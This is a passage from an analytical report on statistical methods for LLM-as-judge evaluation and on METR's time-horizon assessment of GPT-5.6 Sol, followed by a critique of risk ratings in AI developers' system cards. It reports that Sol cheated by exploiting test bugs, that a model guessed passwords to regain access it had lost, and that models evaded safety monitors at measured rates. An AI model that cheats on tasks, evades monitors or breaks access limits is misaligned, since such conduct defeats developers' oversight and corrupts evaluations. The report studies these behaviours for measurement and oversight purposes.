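Their sum is 0.000822. Dividing by 0.7² gives 0.00168, and the square root of that is the standard error, 4.1 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 8 points either way, from 72% to 88%. The ordinary interval for the raw score is only 2.6 points either way, from 73% to 79%, and it does not include the true value of 80%.

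Most of the uncertainty comes from q₁, because most outputs are right and a small error in q₁ therefore affects most of the verdicts. Grading more outputs would barely narrow the interval, which would still be about 7 points either way even with an unlimited number.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each hand-checked group and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, this gives an interval of 73% to 89%. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, treating the votes as correct and using a tenth of them as the hand-checked sample. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time, depending on the model.

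### Which outputs to hand-check

An evaluator who can afford 200 hand-checks doesn't have to divide them equally between right and wrong outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample, such as ten of each, to get a rough estimate of the grader's error rates. The evaluator then divides the whole budget so that

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

In the example, the ratio is about 0.45, which means 62 wrong outputs and 138 right ones. The interval narrows from ±8.0 points to ±7.4 points.

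The rule is hard to apply because an evaluator usually learns which outputs are wrong only by having someone check them. If one output in five is wrong, finding 100 wrong ones takes about 500 checks. A random sample of 200 would contain about 160 correct and 40 wrong outputs, and would also give an interval of plus or minus 7.4 points. The rule is more useful when an evaluator already has a large collection of labelled outputs to choose from. An evaluator could also plant errors in correct outputs, but if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, the grader will look more accurate than it is.

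### When hand-checking alone is more precise

People who judged that random sample of 200 outputs would find about 80% of them right. The ordinary interval for this figure is 5.5 points either way, compared with 7.4 points for the corrected score, so the evaluator would have got a more precise estimate by using the human judgements alone.

Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which a grader is worth using. A grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must be more than about 85% accurate, even with an unlimited number of test outputs. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences.

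An evaluator can get more from the same data with prediction-powered inference, a family of methods compared by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The simple version takes the grader's pass rate on the test outputs and adds the average difference between human and grader verdicts on the hand-checked sample. A tuned version starts with the human verdicts instead:

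estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the test outputs − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people accept 82% of the sample, while the grader accepts 78% of the sample and 76% of the test outputs. The sample was probably a little easier than the test, so the estimate should be below 82%. The evaluator calculates λ, the weight given to the grader, from the data. Here λ is about 0.51, which lowers the estimate to 81%. If the grader were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely on the human verdicts alone.

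| Method, with 200 randomly chosen hand-checks | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 5.5 |
| Correction formula | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple | 5.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 4.4 |

An evaluator without a grader would need about 310 hand-checks to match the tuned version, so the grader's verdicts are worth about 110 hand-checks.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the simple version is more precise than the correction formula unless the grader is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than the tuned version for yes-or-no verdicts. They also tried the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and the correction formula's were 76 to 96. But only 41 to 49 votes served as the hand-checked sample for each pair of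 models, and the ordinary formula would give intervals of 24 to 26 points from those votes alone. The graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, apparently added little precision.

One advantage of the correction formula is that the hand-checked sample doesn't need the same share of right outputs as the test. Suppose the evaluator uses the balanced sample of 100 right and 100 wrong outputs. People accept 50% of it and the grader accepts 55%, so simple prediction-powered inference subtracts 5 points from the raw 76% and gives 71%. The formula still gives 80%, because it corrects for the grader's errors on right and wrong outputs separately. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason.

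The choice therefore depends on where the hand-checked sample came from. Tuned prediction-powered inference is better if people checked a random selection of the outputs being scored. If they checked other outputs, the evaluator needs the correction formula and has to assume that the grader's error rates are the same for both sets. That may not hold if, for instance, the new outputs are longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, but each group then needs enough hand-checks.

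### Sharing one hand-checked sample between models

A developer who compares many models will be tempted to hand-check one model's outputs and apply the grader's error rates to all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong. If models A and B share the same q₀ and q₁, the difference between their corrected scores is

(p_A − p_B) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

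For any useful but imperfect grader, the denominator is between 0 and 1. The correction therefore widens the raw gap and never changes which model is ahead, even when the worse model has the higher raw score.

For example, suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. The grader accepts 90% of A's right outputs but only 85% of B's, perhaps because B's answers are terse. It rejects 80% of the wrong outputs from both. A then scores 76% and B scores 72%. With 1,000 outputs from each, the 4.0-point gap has a 95% interval of ±3.8 points, so A appears to be better. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the gap to 5.7 points, with an interval of about ±5.5. A still appears to be better even though the models are equally accurate, and the evaluator can now claim that the result accounts for the grader's mistakes.

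Hand-checking 100 correct outputs from each model would probably not reveal the problem. The 95% interval for the difference in acceptance rates would be about 9 points either way, which is too wide to detect a 5-point difference reliably.

Fiedler found a false winner of this kind in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning with the final answer removed. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels. A random third of the questions served as the hand-checked sample and the rest as the test set. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

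| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction formula, Qwen's sample for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction formula, separate samples | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate samples | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

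Qwen and Gemma were practically tied in maths, but Qwen came out ahead both in the raw scores and after the shared correction. Mistral, the grader, had accepted 95% of Qwen's right answers and 89% of Gemma's. In biology Gemma was better, but after the shared correction it was 33 points behind Qwen.

Separate samples require twice as many labels. When Fiedler halved the number from each model to keep the total the same, the tuned method gave −0.9 points in maths, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. This interval is wide, but it includes the true value, so it is more useful to a buyer than a narrow interval that puts the wrong model ahead.

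To detect these problems, Fiedler recommends calculating J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model. J is the share of right outputs that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, so it is zero when the grader accepts both at the same rate. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which was a clear warning. In maths, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false winner. A shared sample can therefore mislead even when it passes this check.

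Even the tuned method missed the true difference in biology. Fiedler attributes this to the grader's poor quality, but an unlucky sample may explain it better. When the grader is weak, the method relies mainly on the reference labels in the sample, and Fiedler drew only one random sample per subject. Using a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, with the same sample gave almost the same overestimate (+13.3).

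Fiedler's checklist asks evaluators to do seven things in a report:

1. Say whether each score is raw or corrected, and name the method.
2. Treat the score of a single model and the comparison of two models as separate problems.
3. Give the size of the hand-checked sample, say whether the models shared it, and justify any sharing.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they include.
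5. Give q₀, q₁ and J with intervals.
6. For comparisons, give the difference in J between the models, also with an interval.
7. Make a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the models.

The sixth item means that a shared sample saves much less work, because the evaluator must hand-check outputs from every model to calculate the difference. Fiedler accepts this drawback and suggests sharing a sample only after such checks have shown that the grader treats those models alike.

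### A regression that estimates grader effects

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, proposes a different method. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimate the quality of the models and the habits of the graders together, in one regression. For marks from 1 to 10, the regression assumes that each mark reflects an underlying score on a continuous scale:

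underlying score = overall average + grader effect + model effect + question effect

The grader effect shows how much more generous or strict a grader is than the others. An evaluator can add a term for the length of the answer, or one for each pairing of grader and model to see whether a grader favours its own developer's models. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about the likely size of each effect and updates them with the data. The result is a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate.

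It can also treat graders as two groups, people and models. If one person has marked only a few answers, their estimated strictness moves towards the average for people. This makes better use of small samples than treating each grader separately.

Dubois and colleagues also use the regression to explain disagreement. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can also handle several graders and count large disagreements as worse than small ones. In their example, alpha was below zero, which means the graders agreed less than they would by chance. Alpha rose substantially when they removed the effect of each grader's average strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in strictness, which an evaluator can adjust for, rather than random marking.

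A regression with only a general grader effect can make a score less accurate. In the invented example, the grader is slightly stricter than people when 80% of outputs are right, reporting 76%. If the evaluator assumes the grader is equally strict on a model that is right 30% of the time, the regression will raise that model's score from 41% to about 47%, further from the true 30%. The term for each pairing of grader and model can fix this, but estimating that term requires human marks for the weaker model too.

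The regression is better when marks have more than two levels, when there are several graders, or when the evaluator wants to know why graders disagree. Lee and colleagues can extend their formula to more levels, but it then needs a rate for every way of confusing one mark with another. A ten-point scale requires 90 such rates, and few evaluators have enough hand-checked outputs to estimate them. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* adds that the regression suits counts, such as the number of mistakes in a response, and data that are limited or noisy.

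For a single pass rate with a random hand-checked sample, tuned prediction-powered inference is simpler than the regression in *Skewed Score* and depends on fewer assumptions. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show that the regression can find effects built into the data, but not how well it describes real graders.

### Graders that disagree with themselves

A model grader may change its verdict when it judges the same output again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases. Its agreement across runs, measured by alpha, was 0.56, and Llama 3.1's was 0.27. When the task was to decide whether a summary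 was consistent with its source, their alphas were 0.79 and 0.33.

Taking the majority of three verdicts on the summaries raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. An evaluator can also make a model always choose its most likely verdict, which removes the variation between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which was no more than the ordinary variation between runs. The stronger objection is that a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, and the evaluator can no longer see which verdicts were close calls.

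A pass rate can stay stable even when individual verdicts change between runs. If a fifth of the verdicts on 1,000 outputs are effectively coin flips, most of the changes cancel out, and the pass rate typically moves by only about 0.7 points between runs. The nearly constant rates that GPT-5.5 produced in Microsoft's audit therefore don't show that it gave each transcript the same verdict every time.

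The ordinary interval for a single run already includes this randomness. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the variance from verdicts that change between runs, just as adding human graders reduces only the variance between graders. If chance decided a fifth of the verdicts, averaging five runs would narrow the raw score's interval in the invented example from 2.6 points either way to 2.3. An evaluator who counted five runs of 1,000 outputs as 5,000 independent verdicts would report 1.2 points either way, about half the correct figure.

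Repeated runs have even less effect on the corrected score, because most of its uncertainty comes from the hand-checked sample. Five runs on the test outputs would narrow its interval from ±8.0 points to ±7.8. More hand-checks would usually be a better use of the money.

Fiedler's study shows how to include repeated runs in the calculation. Mistral Large judged each test answer five times, and Fiedler averaged the five verdicts into one figure per question. He then calculated an interval with the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random from the data, allowing repeats, recalculating the result each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. He drew the hand-checked and test questions separately, and kept both models' answers to a question together so that a hard question affected both.

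The evaluator must also measure the error rates of the same procedure that produced the score. An average over five runs has the same expected pass rate as one run, so Fiedler could estimate the error rates from single runs. A majority vote of five runs has different error rates from a single run, so an evaluator who uses a majority vote should also run the grader five times on the hand-checked sample.

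### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat the reference labels as correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that people either agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. When an output has more than one defensible verdict, as in some GDPval comparisons, there may be no single true pass rate.

Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected pass rate. In the earlier example, 80% of the 1,000 outputs are right. If the people who hand-check a random sample accept every right output but also 10% of the wrong ones, they will label 82% of outputs as right, and the correction formula will give the same figure. If they accept 65% of the wrong outputs, as Wen and colleagues' hurried readers did after the model had one kind of training, the formula will give 93%. That is 13 points from the truth, while the raw score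 was 4 points away, and the interval does not account for this error.

If the grader and the people who check it are persuaded by the same wrong answers, the grader's measured error rates will be lower than its true ones. A larger hand-checked sample would narrow the interval around the corrected pass rate but would not remove this error.

Even an official answer key can be the wrong standard for measuring a grader's errors. Fiedler's labels recorded whether a model chose the correct option, but the graders had to decide whether its reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach that option. A grader that followed these instructions and rejected a lucky guess would be counted as making a false rejection. Both graders accepted only 75% of Gemma's right answers in biology, and some of the rest may have had poor reasoning.

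If experts recheck some of the labels and overturn many of them in one direction, the evaluator should relabel the sample before using it to correct the pass rate.

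## One METR evaluation, three results

An evaluator can correct a score for the grader's errors only after deciding what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended heavily on that decision. Sol often cheated on its tasks, and METR's estimate of its ability was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

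### How METR calculates a time horizon

These hours describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts.

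Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.

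In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths. In four of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, it gets the required result by cheating.

| | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating attempts dropped | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tasks passed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1-hour tasks passed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4-hour tasks passed | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
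| 16-hour tasks passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 50% time horizon | 5.5 hours | 6.9 hours | 17 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 2.0 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.6 hours |

Relabelling 4 of the 40 attempts triples the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, changes much less because it depends more on the shorter tasks. The 17-hour estimate is also slightly longer than the longest task, so no task was long enough to test whether the model's success rate falls to one half there.

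### Three ways to count cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. METR flags suspicious attempts by hand and with language models and keyword searches. Several human reviewers then check the flagged attempts and decide which to rescore. The labels depend on these graders' judgement, so some may be wrong.

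| How METR counted Sol's cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. Each interval therefore shows how far the estimate might have moved with different tasks and attempts under the same labelling rule. This is why the first interval can exclude both other estimates, even though all three come from the same test. The second interval also excludes the first estimate.

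A single interval wide enough to include all three results would make a choice between definitions look like sampling error. A company that wants usable software has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what Sol could do honestly faces the harder question of how often it would have solved the tasks it cheated on if it had not cheated. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that it never would have, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Dropping them assumes that it would have succeeded about as often as it did on other attempts at similar tasks.

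If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the usual rule is probably the closest of the three. If it cheated because that was quicker, the usual rule could considerably underestimate Sol's ability. An evaluator could investigate by fixing the bugs, forbidding the shortcuts more explicitly and rerunning the affected tasks. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

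Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The remaining results only weakly constrain the task length at which the curve falls to one half, and some of the redrawn samples give an extremely long one. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR's suite already had few long tasks. METR (2026) estimates that 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

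METR's three estimates show how much the result depends on the labelling rule. Microsoft's researchers showed a similar dependence when they changed the standard of evidence in ASSERT. METR's report would be more informative if it also stated how many attempts were relabelled and how often the reviewers disagreed. If a small number of attempts accounted for most of the difference between the estimates, a second team could recheck them in a few days.

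### Modelling choices and Claude Opus 4.6

The choice of curve and the estimated task lengths also affect the result, and METR's interval doesn't account for either. In March 2026 a researcher at METR tested how much such choices matter, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

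| Change to the method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

The first change gives Opus 4.6 better marks but lowers its score. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fit flattens the curve to accommodate the failures. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the score. Using one slope for all models avoids some of this distortion, and of the methods compared, it best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

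A model might do better on public tasks because it saw them in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. The researcher suspects the difference just reflects how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

The task lengths are uncertain because people work at different speeds and METR had to estimate many of the times. According to the researcher's analysis, about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, the researcher added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the time horizon changed,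 and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is so rough that, for the most capable models, the researcher couldn't rule out a correction anywhere between zero and 60%.

The published interval of 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to include all the alternatives in the table, though it was not designed to cover them. Sol's interval, by contrast, did not include the results of the other ways of counting cheating. But a reader who sees only the 5-to-66-hour interval can't tell that the alternatives in the table all give figures below 12 hours.

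The researcher considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and the interval accounts for it. When METR enlarged and revised its task suite in January, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which was within the earlier interval of 68 to 281. But an interval doesn't account for mistakes in the calculation. Until March, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%.

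### What supports the judgement about self-improvement

METR does "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities. It still concludes that Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore does not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it meets the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's framework for classifying dangerous capabilities.

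This is consistent, since other evidence can support a conclusion when one measurement fails. METR bases its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It doesn't name the benchmarks or give the scores, so readers can't check this part of the evidence.

Some of the public evidence points the same way. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded from OpenAI's safety report that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Anthropic's Mythos. Sol scored higher than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, but he didn't think that result was representative.

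The trend is weaker support. It gives a reason to expect no sudden leap, but it can't show that none has occurred, and finding such leaps is one of the main reasons to test a new model. The argument also requires the existing state of the art to be below the Critical threshold, which METR assumes without defending. The conclusion may well be right, but Sol's time horizon is very little evidence for it. METR also attaches no probability to the conclusion, so, as with verbal risk ratings, readers can't tell how much doubt remains.

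### OpenAI's right to approve the report

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR discloses this at the top of the summary and explains in a footnote that the two sides informally understood OpenAI's role as checking for confidential information, not approving the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

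But METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The judgement about the Critical threshold may be one such conclusion, since it depends partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

Letting developers block reports distorts the public record more than it distorts any one report. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, reaches a reassuring conclusion about 90 and an alarming one about 10, and developers block half of the alarming reports. The public then sees 90 reassuring reports and 5 alarming ones, so about 5% are alarming instead of 10%. Each reassuring report is as reliable as it would have been without blocking, provided the evaluator didn't soften it to get approval.

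Withheld evidence is a separate problem. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. The same is true of the unnamed benchmark scores in the Sol evaluation.

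### How the press reported the figures

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives the 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures but omits the third estimate, which it describes as too uncertain to use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also presents the result as varying between 11.3 and over 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Buntz both include all three figures, but eWeek gives an interval only for the first, and Buntz only for the 71 hours.

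All four articles told readers that METR did not trust any of the figures, but they reported the intervals less consistently. Transformer describes Sol's 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 but less impressive than Claude Mythos. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't support that ranking, because it includes the estimates for both models (about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview). Buntz's article gives an extremely wide interval for one estimate and none for the 11.3 hours, which could make the lower figure look precise.

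Some coverage also dropped METR's other qualifications. METR compared Sol's cheating only with that of public models it had run on one harness. eWeek kept both limits, but The Decoder's headline extended the claim to every earlier model. Buntz reported METR's conclusion about the Critical threshold without the grounds for it, so his readers don't learn how METR could be confident enough to rule out a dangerous capability in a model it couldn't measure.

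### METR's new tasks in November

By August 2026 METR had not added Sol to its public list of time horizons. On 20 November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

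Longer tasks should make high estimates more reliable, because the curve can cross one half within the range that METR has tested. METR would still have to decide how to count an attempt in which the model cheats. Scoring the open-ended tasks also depends more on human judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. A program can't make that judgement, so the result depends on how demanding the employees were.

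## Words for risk in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety reports

METR attached no probability to its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies that build such models rarely attach one to theirs. Developers publish a system card with each new model to report their tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rated alignment risk "very low". Alignment risk is the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its GPT-6 Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity.

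Neither "very low" nor "cannot rule out" gives the reader a probability. "Very low" is an estimate of the risk, while "cannot rule out" means that the evidence is not enough to exclude it.

### From "very low" to "low" in three weeks

On 14 August Anthropic changed its alignment rating to "low" in a Risk Report that covers all its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has the same rating, as does the card for Claude Opus 5.5 from later that month.

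Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it changed the rating to reflect "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It still believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Press coverage, however, presented the change as a rise in risk. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic harm.

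That may sound contradictory, but doubt about an argument can raise a probability. Let q be the chance that the argument for safety is flawed, r₁ the risk if it is sound and r₂ the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is

(1 − q) × r₁ + q × r₂

Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. If q, the probability that the argument is flawed, rises from 1% to 10%, the overall risk rises from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 900. The risk is more than five times as high, even though the argument is still probably sound.

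Anthropic did not treat doubt the same way throughout the August report. It was also less confident about the risk from automated AI research, because its most concrete tests had become too easy and it saw early signs of acceleration, but it left that rating at "low". The two decisions may be compatible if "low" covers a wide range, but nobody outside the company can check this without a definition.

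Risk ratings can also be inconsistent within a single document. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section said "very low". A reader who saw only the original summary would have thought that the August report left the rating unchanged.

### What the rating refers to

A probability needs a defined event and a period of time. Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes that are substantially enabled by misaligned actions" in the Opus 5 card, and the risk of "catastrophic harm caused by misalignment" in the Mythos 5.1 card. The second description is narrower, because an outcome can be significantly harmful without being catastrophic. If Anthropic intended the difference, the move from "very low" to "low" understates how much its estimate rose. If both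 phrases describe the same event, a fixed definition would have made that clear. Neither assessment gives a period, so the rating could apply to the months before the next model or to the whole time the model is in use.

"Risk" can also mean either the probability of harm or that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Anthropic's rating is based partly on the claim that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", which uses the second meaning. Expected harm can be low because the harm is unlikely or because it would be small.

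Anthropic has used nearly the same words for several levels of risk. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) described the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and in February 2026 the company called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". For Claude Mythos Preview, it again called the risk "very low" but added that it was higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also describes the risk as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". These comparisons show the direction of change, but a risk can rise several times in a row and still be called "very low" each time.

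The overall rating also combines different dangers. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic assessed eight pathways to harm, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company. If each of eight independent pathways had a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 0.8%. Readers need to know whether "very low" describes each pathway or all of them together.

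### The evidence for the alignment rating

Anthropic based the Opus 5 rating largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which was already rated "very low". Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic had also monitored the model in training and in internal use. In one case, an early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Attempts to get round restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or 100 in every million. Anthropic did not count such attempts as a significant risk because the model was trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

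The comparison is only as reliable as the earlier rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the same method in the card for Opus 4.8, an earlier model, where Anthropic relied on the risk assessment of Mythos Preview because Opus 4.8 was less capable. The critic argues that "the card's reassurance outruns the evidence it can actually give", partly because models may recognise that they are being tested and partly because similar models judge the results. The critic says the evidence doesn't establish how safe Opus 4.8 was, but doesn't claim that it was unsafe.

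For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated each argument in the August report. The first is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. One test, LinuxArena, measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitoring system catching it. Mythos 5.1 did so between 1.6 and 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had meanwhile given its monitoring system a stronger model. Mythos Preview had evaded the old system in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new one in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason at length first and in 22% when it couldn't. Anthropic reports these figures, so readers can judge its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. The 13.9% supports that conclusion and the 22% counts against it, so it depends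 on which setting matters more and how large a difference counts as significant.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its alignment evidence is somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's outline of the August report, adds that deliberate underperformance by a model is hard to detect, and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report. Readers learn much more about the strength of the evidence from these details than from the word "low".

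### When tests can no longer exclude a danger

Anthropic used to run a set of AI research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked the skills needed to speed up AI research dramatically. Opus 5 beat the thresholds on all but two of the tests. Anthropic therefore stopped treating them as evidence that the model was below the company's danger threshold, and didn't run them on Mythos 5.1.

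When a model passes a rule-out test, its developer "cannot rule out" that it is dangerous, but how likely that is depends on how many harmless models would also pass. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and every model with the capability passes. If 80% of models without it also pass, a pass raises the probability only to 12%. If 5% of them pass, the probability rises to 69%.

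Anthropic still judged that neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. The most important evidence on replacement was that researchers who had used the models every day did not think the models were close to replacing them all. This evidence is expert opinion about a product made by the experts' own employer.

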